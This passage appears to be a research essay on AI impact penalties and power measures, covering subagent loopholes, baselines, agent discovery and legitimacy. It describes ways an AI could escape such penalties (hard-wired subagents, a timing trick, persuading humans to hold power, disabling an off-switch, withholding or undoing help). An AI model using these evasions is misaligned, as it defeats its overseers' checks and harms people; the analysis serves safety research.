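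Armstrong later described how a subagent could behave differently in the rollouts and in reality. The subagent is programmed to keep the AI's measured power unchanged as long as the AI behaves as it would in a rollout. The AI then does something trivially different, which signals that the rollout's assumptions no longer hold, and the subagent becomes almost unconstrained. This would be less effective against an all-agent penalty, because a subagent waiting for a signal still has a high attainable utility if it could soon become powerful. Because of discounting, the penalty would still leave out much of any power that was many steps away.

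### Twenty billion questions

Another way to avoid the subagent problem is to measure changes in the world rather than in any agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggests describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The paper calls this approach "twenty billion questions". The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

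The penalty compares the probabilities of different outcomes with the AI on and off:

R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

Here w is one complete set of values for all the chosen quantities. To make sure there is a meaningful "off" case, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start-up signal down a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI estimates the difference itself, so nobody has to measure the billions of quantities. The designers must leave out anything tied too closely to the AI's being on, such as its own electricity use. They could keep the whole county's electricity use on the list if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. In a simpler version from Naiff and Goel, the penalty is the expected size of the largest change in any one quantity.

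Armstrong showed that an AI cannot use subagents to get around such a measure under the inaction baseline. If a robot moves the Shanghai stock exchange, the closing numbers change by the same amount whether the AI controls the robot, the robot acts independently or the AI moves the exchange itself. But under the stepwise baseline, even this measure fails once the AI does nothing.

The measure can miss new abilities, however, because it reacts to changes in the world. An AI could build a powerful subagent without penalty until one of the listed quantities changed. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set every quantity as it liked, so the method has to stop the AI before then. An all-agent penalty can respond earlier because it counts the subagent's power before the subagent uses it. If its list of agents is complete, it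 also shares some of the measure's resistance to subagents, since moving an ability from one agent to another no longer hides it, but it would still miss a recipient that isn't on the list.

### Turner's revised own-power penalty

In late February 2020, soon after Armstrong's posts, Turner proposed a repair that needs no list of agents. An AI gains power, on this argument, so that it can pursue its own goal better. A penalty based on unrelated auxiliary goals leaves room for tricks that raise its ability to pursue the real goal while holding the auxiliary numbers steady. Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary goals with the AI's task reward, R, and penalized only increases:

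Penalty = λ · max(E[V_R(s_a)] − E[V_R(s_∅)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

V_R is the AI's attainable utility for its task, and s_a and s_∅ are the next states if it acts or does nothing. The numerator measures how much the action improves the AI's prospects for future reward. It excludes reward from the current step, so the AI isn't penalized for completing its task. The denominator is what the AI would lose by doing nothing for one step. If an action improves its prospects by only 0.01, but it would also lose about 0.01 by doing nothing for a step, the penalty is roughly λ. This scaling is meant to stop an AI from avoiding a later shutdown with almost no penalty, which one-step comparisons otherwise allow. If doing nothing is already optimal, the denominator is zero, and the AI does nothing.

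This penalty can apply to subagents without identifying them. If the task reward R counts a button press by any robot, building a robot that will press the button sooner improves the AI's prospects for R. The AI could avoid the penalty by making the robot keep those prospects from improving, but then the AI would lose the benefit of building the robot. In a gridworld with an off-switch, Turner found that the revised AI disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the original did so at values up to 1.

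Armstrong replied that the revised penalty is still zero whenever the AI does nothing, so the AI only has to get through the construction without a penalty. To do this, it can program the subagent to restrain the AI for one turn and then pursue R if construction finishes on time, but to pursue R immediately if the AI pauses and finishes one turn late. Either way they lose one turn, so the AI's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or pauses, and the penalty is zero at each step. Turner credited a commenter, Ofer, with first spotting the issue. Armstrong traced it to the AI's ability to restrict its own future actions, which changes the attainable utility that the penalty measures.

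Turner basically agreed with this diagnosis but expected a better design to fix the problem, as had happened with earlier objections to attainable utility preservation. The remaining fault seemed to be in how the penalty measured inaction. The problem had survived all the other revisions, which Turner accepted as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix.

The timing trick works by changing what the AI can achieve, so it is less effective against a penalty that covers all agents. Finishing the robot raises the robot's own attainable utility from zero to whatever it can now achieve. If the AI had paused instead, the robot would be unfinished and its attainable utility would still be zero, so the two cases now differ under the penalty.

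Others questioned whether Turner's fix made sense even without subagents. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how an AI could optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah was unsure whether repairing broken machines or making people work longer hours would count as an increase. Krakovna expected the AI to either do nothing or pursue its reward as usual, depending on λ, and thought that testing in one gridworld was far too little. Turner conceded that the equations did not work as well as hoped, but still thought they closed some loopholes.

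Krakovna's most concrete objection concerned an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty would apply when the AI read biology textbooks, because reading them would make it better at its task. But it would not apply if the AI carelessly let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, unless the pandemic helped it design viruses. An all-agent penalty that counted losses would penalize the AI heavily for the pandemic, because the people who fell ill or died would lose much or all of their power.

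## What would it do to teaching, tools and other help that makes people more able?

An all-agent penalty that counts rises in power would apply to curing a disease as well as spreading one. If an AI treats a patient who would otherwise have stayed ill, the patient's attainable utility rises above the baseline. Teaching someone to read and publishing a free tool have the same effect. In the earlier comparison of five actions, publishing a free tool incurred the same penalty as the AI taking resources for itself.

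*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. The AI is rewarded for fast production and penalized according to the mass of waste it releases. Some of the possible reactions give off harmless oxygen and others poison. Because only mass counts, the AI has a reason to prefer a little poison to a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, since a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still risks poison. The paper adds that if the AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, with no drawbacks, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. A sum of absolute changes in power has the same defect, because it measures how much people's abilities change but not whether anyone welcomes the change.

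The simplest way for an AI to reduce the penalty is to withhold help. It could also give help and later undo its effects (offsetting), or stop people from becoming more able by their own efforts (interference). Withholding can happen with any baseline, but whether the other two can happen depends on which baseline the designers choose.

### The weight at which a tutor refuses

Suppose an AI tutor earns a task reward of 1 for giving a lesson. The designers measure the student's power with eight auxiliary goals, and the lesson raises the student's attainable utility for each of them by 0.1. Nobody else's power changes, and the student's weight is 1. The all-agent sum is then 0.8, and if the penalty applies once, the tutor's total for the lesson is

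1 − 0.8λ

Doing nothing gives 0, so the tutor refuses to teach once λ exceeds 1.25. An own-power penalty would let it teach at any λ.

Below that weight, the tutor still has a reason to teach badly. Suppose it could earn the same reward by drilling the student for a single exam, which raises attainable utility by only 0.05 per goal. At λ = 1, the tutor scores 0.6 for the drill and 0.2 for the full lesson. Impact penalties are supposed to favour the plan that changes least, but a tutor's job is to change the student.

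The designers could lower λ, but it must be high enough to deter laundering. Suppose the AI could gain an extra 0.5 in task reward by building a robot with an attainable utility of 0.6 for each of the same eight goals. The penalty for building the robot is 4.8λ, which outweighs the gain only if λ is above about 0.104. Any λ between 0.104 and 1.25 therefore produces a tutor that teaches and does not build the robot.

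This range disappears if the tutor gives the same lesson to a large enough class for the same reward of 1. With 12 students the sum is 9.6, and the tutor refuses to teach when λ is above 0.104, the same value at which the robot stops being worth building. With more than 12, no value of λ both allows the lesson and deters building the robot. Giving the tutor a reward of 1 for each student would restore the range, but anyone who learned from the lesson without being enrolled would still add to the penalty and not to the reward.

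### The conveyor-belt experiments

The evidence on offsetting and interference comes mainly from two gridworlds in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, one with a person's sushi on a conveyor belt and the other with a vase on one. The researchers trained a simple learning algorithm for 10,000 episodes in each. For every version of the penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

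In the sushi world, the AI earned 50 for reaching a goal square, and it could get there just as quickly whether or not it pushed the dish off the belt. With no penalty it scored 0.8, because it usually left the dish alone. When the researchers added a penalty on changes in attainable utility, measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0, so the penalty created a problem that was mostly absent without it.

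In the vase world, the AI received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the 20-step episode then continued. Without a penalty, it scored 0.98. The table shows what it did in both worlds under a penalty on rises and falls in its attainable utility.

| Baseline | Takes the sushi off the belt | Puts the rescued vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes |
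| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

These experiments measured the AI's own abilities, and the AI moved only dishes and vases. An all-agent penalty measures people's abilities, so it would give the AI the same incentives toward people. If the baseline is the starting state, a person who studies alone moves further from it every week, and the AI has a reason to stop them. Under the inaction baseline, the AI has a reason to undo a lesson it has given, just as it would take back a device it had lent to its operator. The stepwise baseline avoids both incentives, but it also penalizes subagents the least.

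### Taking help back

Under the inaction baseline, the penalty of 0.8λ for one student applies at every step after the lesson. At λ = 0.2 that is 0.16 per step, so the total penalty exceeds the tutor's reward of 1 within seven steps. The tutor will therefore do better to make the student forget the lesson or, if it can't, never to teach it.

Some undoing is welcome, though. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. A stepwise penalty with rollouts counts the broken vase when the AI opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the AI has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues say an AI should undo effects that only helped it do the task, but not the effects the task was meant to bring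 about. A hospital AI that gives a surgeon temporary access to a patient's records should withdraw the access after the operation but leave the patient cured. An all-agent sum counts both the access and the cure as extra power.

Naiff and Goel think that undoing a change soon after it happens is often desirable and rarely very harmful, but that undoing an old change may do severe harm because people have since made decisions that depend on it. For example, if a patient has taken a job that a treatment made possible and the AI then withdraws the treatment, the patient could lose the job as well.

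Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest solving this by rewarding the AI in every state where the task remains done. The tutor would then receive a reward of 1 for each step at which the student still knew the material, and would leave the student alone as long as λ stayed below 1.25. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the AI to pursue it regardless of side effects. They also point out that a continuing reward gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown. This counts against the solution, because penalizing gains in an AI's own power is partly meant to stop it from evading shutdown.

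*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) proposes another repair, restarting the inaction baseline whenever the AI receives a task reward. The student's new knowledge then becomes part of the baseline, so the tutor gains nothing by removing it. But so does a robot that the AI finished before collecting the reward, and the penalty for it stops. Krakovna would add rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects, which would limit the gap to growth that the rollouts failed to predict.

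### Holding people back

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper also gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the safeguard, and checks whether any behaviour scores better than the default of doing nothing. If one does, the AI has a reason to interfere that doesn't come from its task. An all-agent penalty with the inaction baseline passes this test in a world without chance, because an AI that does nothing always stays at the baseline. Its penalty is therefore zero, and no behaviour can score better.

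The paper's experiments fit this reasoning, though they used a related safeguard, a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the AI took the sushi in every episode because some future task might involve it. With an inaction baseline, it never took the sushi. In a version that estimated the values with a small neural network, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

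The penalty can count gains that are due to chance rather than to the AI. Suppose a student working alone has an even chance of mastering a skill that raises her attainable utility for some goal from 0.2 to 0.8. If the AI compares what happens with the average outcome of inaction, the baseline is 0.5. A student who succeeds is 0.3 above it even though the AI has done nothing, so the AI has a reason to hold her back. To avoid this, the AI would have to compare her outcome with the one she would have had under inaction with the same luck. Krakovna and colleagues favour that kind of comparison, but say it is unclear how to make it outside a simulation.

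A commenter on Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) attributed the subagent loophole to the baseline term in attainable utility preservation and asked what would happen if designers deleted it. The penalty would then depend on the level of the AI's attainable utility, Σ|Q_i(s,a)|, instead of on changes in it. The commenter warned that this would give the AI an incentive to stop any human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal, because the formula does not distinguish humans from subagents.

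Turner disagreed, saying that the modified penalty would stop people from actually optimizing the goal, but only if the AI could observe the full state of the world. If it could observe only part of it, Turner thought the modification "a pretty decent idea". Turner didn't explain the distinction. Perhaps it is that such an AI's auxiliary rewards depend on what it observes, so whatever people achieve out of its sight would not count toward the penalty.

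Turner was right about this penalty. Like the robot in Armstrong's corridor, a person who could press the red button but never will adds nothing to Q_i, whereas someone who is on the way to press it, or who would press it if the AI asked, does add to Q_i.

The commenter's warning becomes correct once the penalty covers all agents, because V_k^i measures what a person could do, whether or not they intend to do it. If teaching themselves a skill raises someone's attainable utility from 0.3 to 0.6, a penalty on the level of attainable utility is twice as large for that person at every later step, so the AI has a reason to interrupt their studying. Limiting what the AI can observe would do little to prevent this, since the penalty would apply to whatever ability the AI inferred. An all-agent penalty therefore needs a baseline in which people go on learning without the AI's help.

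### Help that spreads

Even with such a baseline, the penalty for a single act of help can keep growing. Suppose the tutor's student teaches the lesson to one new person each week, and each of them also gains 0.8. With one step per week, the all-agent sum is 0.8 in the first week, 1.6 in the second and 8 in the tenth, for a total of 44. The lesson still earns a single reward of 1, so a tutor that looks ten weeks ahead, without discounting, refuses to teach it if λ is above about 0.023. If the student told nobody, the total would be 8 and the limit would be 0.125. This gives the tutor a reason to choose students who won't share what they learn.

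The sum grows because nobody in the baseline world has had the lesson. It levels off when there is no one left to teach, and shrinks if people in the baseline world would eventually have learned the same thing elsewhere. If designers removed this effect, the inaction baseline would also miss a robot that becomes more powerful after the AI has built it. A skill that spreads from person to person can produce the same series of numbers as a machine that copies itself.

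Accidental effects also spread. Lindner and colleagues argue that where small actions have large and chaotic consequences, almost everything an AI does leads to a world very different from the baseline. The AI then does nothing unless λ is small, in which case the penalty may fail to prevent real harm. The problem is worse for an AI that forecasts better, because it foresees more of the consequences. Suppose an AI tutor could predict how rescheduling a lesson would change who met whom on the bus. It would have to count every resulting gain and loss of ability, and with absolute values the gains and losses would not cancel.

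Lindner and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest comparing probabilities across many possible courses of events instead of comparing one course with another. An all-agent penalty could do this by comparing each person's expected attainable utility with and without the AI's action. Most of the bus effects would average out, but the spread of reading is a predictable gain, so it would still appear in the averages.

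### Can designers spare useful help?

Lowering λ for everything is the crudest response. With a class of more than 12, a weight low enough to allow the lesson also lets the AI build the robot. Even where a suitable range of weights exists, designers may miss it because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, lowering the weight in fixed steps can take it straight from a value that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour.

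Giving people a lower weight than machines allows more teaching and still rules out the robot, but it reopens laundering, with people as the recipients. If each person counts for a tenth as much as a robot, a class of 30 produces a sum of 2.4, and the tutor teaches at any λ up to about 0.42. At λ = 0.2 it gives the lesson, and the penalty for the robot still exceeds the gain. But suppose the AI can equip a cooperative person with the robot's abilities, for the same gain of 0.5. The penalty is now 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.1, so it equips the person. Naiff and Goel note that an AI could convince a human to do its bidding instead of building a subagent, and the lower weight gives that option the smaller penalty.

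An allowance would exempt a certain amount of change from the penalty, and its effect depends on whether it applies to each act or to each recipient. If the first unit of change from each act is exempt, the lesson incurs no penalty, but the AI can also give a robot 4.8 units of ability without penalty, in five upgrades of 0.96. An allowance for each recipient blocks that, but lets the AI give many people small abilities that matter only in combination, such as the keys to the vault.

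A single allowance covering everyone together works better. If 4 units are free at any one time, the tutor can teach five students, and the designers can set a high λ for anything beyond that without affecting those lessons. The AI can still launder up to 4 units through a robot. But the allowance has to grow with the scale of the help. Teaching 30 people takes 24 units, which is enough for five of the original robots, and under the inaction baseline a lesson that spreads will eventually use up any fixed allowance.

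Exempting help that a person has asked for seems closest to what designers want. The exemption would have to cover only increases in the requester's own power, or someone could ask for a robot and the robot's power would go uncounted. Even then, an AI that wants a particular person to have access to a laboratory could persuade them to ask for it. Designers could exempt only requests that the person would have made if the AI had done nothing, but the AI would then have to estimate what that person would have thought without its influence. A sincere request can also come from someone whose plans happen to suit the AI's goal. The exemption therefore reopens laundering through people, to a degree that depends on how persuasive the AI is. It also doesn't cover help that spreads, because the people a student goes on to teach never asked the AI for anything.

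Lindner and colleagues mention that a high penalty could prompt the AI to ask its designers for feedback instead of reducing its reward. Under an all-agent penalty, the tutor could then propose a class of 30 and wait for an answer. Persuasion would be somewhat harder than with a request exemption, because the person deciding would not be the person gaining the ability. But reviewers would have to judge every large class, treatment programme and publication, and spot the occasional proposal whose beneficiary was working for the AI.

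## Which agents count, and how much should each one's power weigh?

An all-agent penalty covers only the agents on its list, so designers need a way to tell what belongs on it. People clearly belong, and so does a robot that chooses its own route. Armstrong's subagent is a harder case. The AI hard-wires it to walk past the red button, so in one sense the subagent could never have pressed the button.

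Armstrong illustrated the problem with a boulder, which the AI could roll down the short corridor instead of sending a robot. It makes no sense to ask how well the boulder would do if it decided to turn towards the red button, because its momentum determines where it goes. The robot's program determines where the robot goes in much the same way. But the all-agent penalty depends on this kind of question, since V_k^i is what agent i would achieve if it did its best for goal k.

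Armstrong suspected that identifying subagents was an unsolvable problem. Krakovna's goal of reaching any state other than the starting one avoids this problem because it responds to any lasting change, whether the AI builds a subagent or pushes a boulder. But this solution works only for a penalty on the AI's own attainable utility. An all-agent penalty must also calculate the subagent's attainable utility, so the designers need to know that the subagent exists and what it could do.

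### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

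Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. Experimenters then move the cheese so it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its behaviour depends on how the world works. As a check, they cut the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. A mouse that was choosing in order to get the cheese should now stop responding to the cheese's location.

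A hard-wired robot fails this test, as the boulder does. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat also fails, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They say the same of most trained AI systems once training has stopped. They would count the thermostat and the process that created it as one agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently. By the same reasoning, the AI and its robot form one agent, since the AI would have programmed the robot differently for a different corridor.

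The AI already has a reason to hard-wire its subagent: doing so keeps its own measured power from rising. If designers tested only the finished machine for agency, hard-wiring would also keep the subagent from being counted as an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that, under certain conditions, parts that never adapt cannot add up to a whole that does. A whole fleet of hard-wired robots could therefore go uncounted too, however dangerous it was.

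Counting a machine together with its maker can merge agents that designers need to keep apart. Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithm to an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer. Because the two share a goal, the algorithm attributed all their decisions to a single agent. Merging an AI with its subagent would be convenient because the calculation would then give their joint power. But if the algorithm merged an AI with its operator, the AI could take over the operator's abilities without changing the combined agent's power.

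The test also requires a lot of information. Experimenters must be able to change how each part of the system responds to the others, and any agents present must be able to learn of the changes. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that agents respond optimally and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes however they like. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the decision's immediate effects as decisions instead. Researchers could run these experiments in a software simulation, but nobody could run them on every firm and machine that an AI might affect.

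*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to this approach because the algorithm can find an agent in one causal model but not in another that is essentially the same, depending on whether the modeller drew the mechanisms as separate variables. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous score. Designers could build this score into the weight w_i so that a borderline machine would count a little. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that outward behaviour is a misleading guide to agency and that we should look at the processes that produce it.

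*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses empowerment as its measure. A system with only one available action controls nothing, however busy it looks, so a boulder has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. The hard-wired robot also has 0 bits if its program is treated as fixed, but if the commands to its motors count as its actions, it has several actions available. The modeller has to choose between these descriptions.

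For a safety penalty, the second choice seems better. Designers could measure what each machine could do if it ran the best program for each goal, whatever program it is running now. A boulder would still have no power, because no program would make it turn. A robot next to the red button would count as one move away from the button. Designers would need a list of machines but no theory of agency. However, this rule would overstate the power of a machine that nobody can reprogram, and it would penalize an AI for repairing an ordinary car.

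### What a missing agent costs

Overstating a machine's power is usually a smaller mistake than leaving the machine out. In the earlier comparison of five actions, the AI, its operator and a bystander started with 4, 3 and 3 bits. Suppose the AI upgrades a machine from 3 bits to 10, and nobody else's abilities change. If the machine is not on the list of agents, the own-power penalty, the all-agent sum and the change in the Gini index are all zero, as are the versions that count only rises, only falls or the largest single change. If it is on the list, the all-agent sum is 7 and the Gini index rises by 0.217.

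An AI that optimizes against the penalty will favour giving power to agents the penalty doesn't cover, so leaving out one category can undo much of the benefit of including the others. This is one reason to include operators, even though doing so penalizes helping them. Otherwise, an AI could give its operator any amount of power without penalty. Bystanders should be included because help for one person can come at another's expense, as it did in Yang and colleagues' gridworlds.

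Other AI systems are the most obvious agents for an AI to shift power to if it wants to avoid a penalty on its own, and they are also the easiest to multiply. If an AI starts 100 copies of itself with 4 bits of power each, the total is 400 bits when each copy counts separately. A rule that treated agents with the same goal as one agent would count only their joint power, which might be far less if the copies mostly duplicated one another's abilities.

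Heitzig and Potham, who count only humans' power in their total, acknowledge that an AI doing research could share all its findings and still gain more power than the people it told, because some findings might make sense only to the AI. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people are also gaining power. That view may be reasonable for an AI whose objective is human power, but it is less reassuring for an AI with some other goal, which could use the extra power later, when people might be unable to stop it.

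### Firms, states and double counting

Firms and states raise the question of when a group is an agent in its own right. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent if doing so predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as a single agent with its own goal.

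The answer depended on the voting system. The model's error was 89% smaller than that of a forecast that ignored the changes when each country adopted the median vote, and 95% smaller under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, in which voters pay according to how their votes affect others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the model did 9% worse than that forecast. The same population can therefore be an agent under one voting system and not under another, so an AI could add a group to the list of agents or remove it by changing the group's rules.

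Listing both a firm and its members can count the same power several times. Suppose an AI gives a firm a tool that raises the firm's attainable utility for some goal by 0.3. If any of its three directors can order the firm to use the tool, each director's attainable utility also rises by 0.3. The increases add up to 1.2, although there is only one tool. Leaving the firm out reduces the sum to 0.9. But if the tool works only when all three directors agree, as in the two-key vault example, no director gains anything alone, and leaving the firm out makes the sum zero.

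Designers could count a group only for what it gains beyond its best-placed member. The firm would then add nothing in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The total in the first case would be 0.9, which is still too high in one respect, since three directors who want different things cannot all direct the tool at once. Heitzig and Potham mention but do not develop an alternative that measures the collective power of every group of people and bases the total on all the results. The number of groups doubles with each person added.

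### Births, deaths and people not yet born

If designers set new people's power to zero in the baseline, as they do for new machines, they would penalize a fertility clinic's AI for every child it helped conceive. The penalty would grow as the child grew up, at least under the inaction baseline. Designers could exempt children, since an AI is unlikely to use a newborn to hide its own gains in power.

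Deaths need the opposite convention. Suppose the AI has 4 bits of power, its operator has 3 and a bystander has 1, which gives a Gini index of 0.25. If the bystander dies and the designers drop them from the list, the index falls to 0.071, so the death appears to have made power more equal. If the bystander stays on the list with 0 bits, the index rises to 0.381. An all-agent sum has a similar problem, because it includes a loss only if the person is still on the list. The dead therefore have to stay on the list at 0 bits for as long as they would have lived in the baseline.

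Heitzig and Potham's total has the same weakness if the population can change. With their inequality-aversion parameter set to 1, one person with 3 bits of power gives a total of 3, and two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. Adding anyone with finite power lowers the total, and removing someone raises it. An AI that maximized this total would have a reason to prevent births, and to favor deaths if the dead dropped out of the calculation. The formula is safer if the population is fixed and still includes people who die. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when the method covers very large numbers of people.

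People not yet born are even harder to account for, because almost anything an AI does may affect which people are born. If a timetable written by an AI changes which couples meet, the next generation will include different people from those in the baseline. A penalty that adds up changes in each individual's power would count the entire power of everyone born as a result, plus that of everyone who would have been born in the baseline but wasn't.

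It would help to compare only the overall distribution of power among future people. Heitzig and Potham's total is anonymous in this way. It depends on how many people have each level of power and not on who they are, so replacing one future child with another who has the same prospects would not change it. But anonymity would be a mistake for people who are already alive. If an AI took 3 bits of power from someone with 5 and gave them to someone with 2, the two would swap power levels. An anonymous measure would record no change, while adding up the size of each person's change would give 6 bits. Designers could therefore track living people individually and future people only as a distribution.

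### Is one person's bit worth the same as another's?

Adding up changes in different agents' power requires a common unit. Ordinary reward functions do not provide one, since multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten makes their attainable utility ten times as large without changing what they would choose. Heitzig and Potham (2025) avoid this problem in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their proposal, by defining a goal as an event that either happens or does not. A person's ability to achieve a goal is then a probability, which is on the same scale of 0 to 1 for everyone. This also rules out a "utility monster", a person whose utility is so large that it outweighs everyone else's.

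Even with a shared scale, the list of goals can distort the measure of power. If the list treats painting a house in each of eight colours as a separate goal, someone who owns some paint gains 3 bits from it, while someone who can choose between leaving the house and staying in gains only 1. The 2026 version of the proposal acknowledges that some goals may have many more variations than others, and suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The designers then no longer choose the list, but the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

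Philosophers have faced the same choice. Amartya Sen's capability approach, on which Heitzig and Potham draw, judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, not by how satisfied they feel. This supports counting goals that people might have as well as the ones they do have, because someone who has adjusted to a narrow life may want very little. Sen's approach does not settle which abilities matter most, but Martha Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. On such a list, being able to leave the house would outweigh being able to choose among any number of paint colours. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are difficult to compile and an AI would have to understand what they mean. As a result, their measure cannot distinguish a trivial option from a vital one.

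The model of each person's competence also affects the comparison. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person picks from a menu of k options and sometimes chooses the wrong one. The formula for their power is

I = log₂ k + 2 log₂(e^β / (e^β + k − 1))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. The formula uses the authors' preferred setting for how much reliability matters. With 19 options, someone with a β of 3 has 2.4 bits of power and someone with a β of 2 has only 0.7, because the longer the menu, the more mistakes they make.

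Suppose the AI removes 13 of the 19 options. Measured power rises from 0.7 to 1.1 bits for the person with a β of 2, but falls from 2.4 to 1.9 bits for the person with a β of 3. It may be right to assign less power to someone who finds the same menu confusing, but an AI that underestimates someone's competence could take away two-thirds of their choices and record an improvement. If it underestimated a whole group, such as elderly patients, the error would bias every comparison between them and everyone else.

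Even if power is measured accurately in bits, every bit need not have equal weight. A person going from 1 bit to 0 loses their last choice between two things, while someone going from 10 bits to 9 still has 512 options. An equally weighted sum counts these losses the same. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the last bit so much weight that no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for its loss.

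Being able to do many things is different from being able to control other people. In *Power: A Radical View*, Steven Lukes argues that shaping what people want is a way of having power over them. A skilled carpenter and the owner of a town's only newspaper could each have 10 bits of power, and a sum would weigh them equally. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence the power of others. Designers could give such influence extra weight, but they would first have to measure it separately.

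### Power that someone should not have

So far, the baseline has protected whatever power people would have had without the AI, however they got it. Suppose criminals lock a hospital out of its records for ransom, and the hospital asks an AI to restore access. If the criminals lose 3 bits of power and the hospital gains 3, the penalty summed over all agents is 6. An AI that had helped the criminals lock the records would have incurred the same penalty, because in a neutral count it makes no difference who is entitled to the power.

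The stepwise baseline penalizes an AI even for taking back power it gave away by mistake. If an AI sends a fraudster a password that gives him 2 bits of power, it incurs a penalty of 2. If it cancels the password a minute later, it incurs another 2. Under the inaction baseline, cancelling the password ends the penalty, because the fraudster would never have had it if the AI had done nothing.

Designers could build a test of legitimacy into the baseline by comparing the world with one in which the criminals had never attacked. Restoring the records would then reduce the penalty to zero, but doing nothing would leave it at 6. The AI would therefore be penalized for every crime it failed to reverse, whether or not anyone had asked it to intervene. This would give it a reason to fight crime everywhere, even though the penalty is meant to keep it from changing too much.

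Changing the weights would be safer. If the criminals' hold on the records is given zero weight, the sum falls to 3, and exempting the return of the hospital's own access brings it to 0. The AI then has no reason to avoid helping the hospital or to look for other criminals.

Someone still has to decide which power is legitimate. If the AI decides, it has an incentive to class an opponent's power as illegitimate, because it could then remove that power without penalty. A legal test is only as reliable as the government behind it. A regime that took power in a coup can outlaw its opponents, and an AI that followed the law would give no weight to what they lost. Designers could instead ask how an agent gained its power, and whether courts, voters or rivals can still take it away. These questions depend less on any one government, but answering them requires the kind of judgement that power penalties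 were supposed to make unnecessary.

Heitzig and Potham's measure partly accounts for legitimacy, because it can model people as following social norms. If someone could rob a bank but would not do so under any goal, that option adds nothing to their measured power. This works badly for the people who matter most to a safety penalty, because modeling them as following norms will understate what they can do.

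The most workable compromise may be for the AI to count everyone's power neutrally by default, and for the designers to exempt a particular act only when an outside authority, such as a court, has approved it. This would prevent the AI from using its own reasoning to justify an exemption. However, the hospital would have to wait for approval, and the AI would remain reluctant to help against a usurper who controlled the courts.

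## Can the power of many agents be measured?

The examples so far have assumed that each agent's power is known. To calculate V_k^i for a real agent, designers need to know what actions the agent can take, how it would pursue goal k, and how everyone else would respond. They also need the same information for the baseline world, which nobody can observe. Naiff and Goel therefore say that any impact penalty requires a prediction model. An own-power penalty requires this information for only one agent, and the designers know what that agent can do because they built it.

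An AI can also learn about its own power by trying different actions, but it cannot make a stranger try every door in a building. Watching the stranger is a poor substitute. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment depends on what an agent's actions cause, so an observed pattern between actions and outcomes counts only if nothing else explains it. If a shopkeeper puts umbrellas in the window whenever the forecast is bad, an observer who relied on the pattern alone could wrongly conclude that the shopkeeper controls the rain.

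### How fast the cost grows

An agent with five actions has 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible action sequences over ten steps, and an exact calculation of its empowerment has to cover all of them. Doing this for 20 agents, in both the present state and the baseline, means covering about 390 million sequences.

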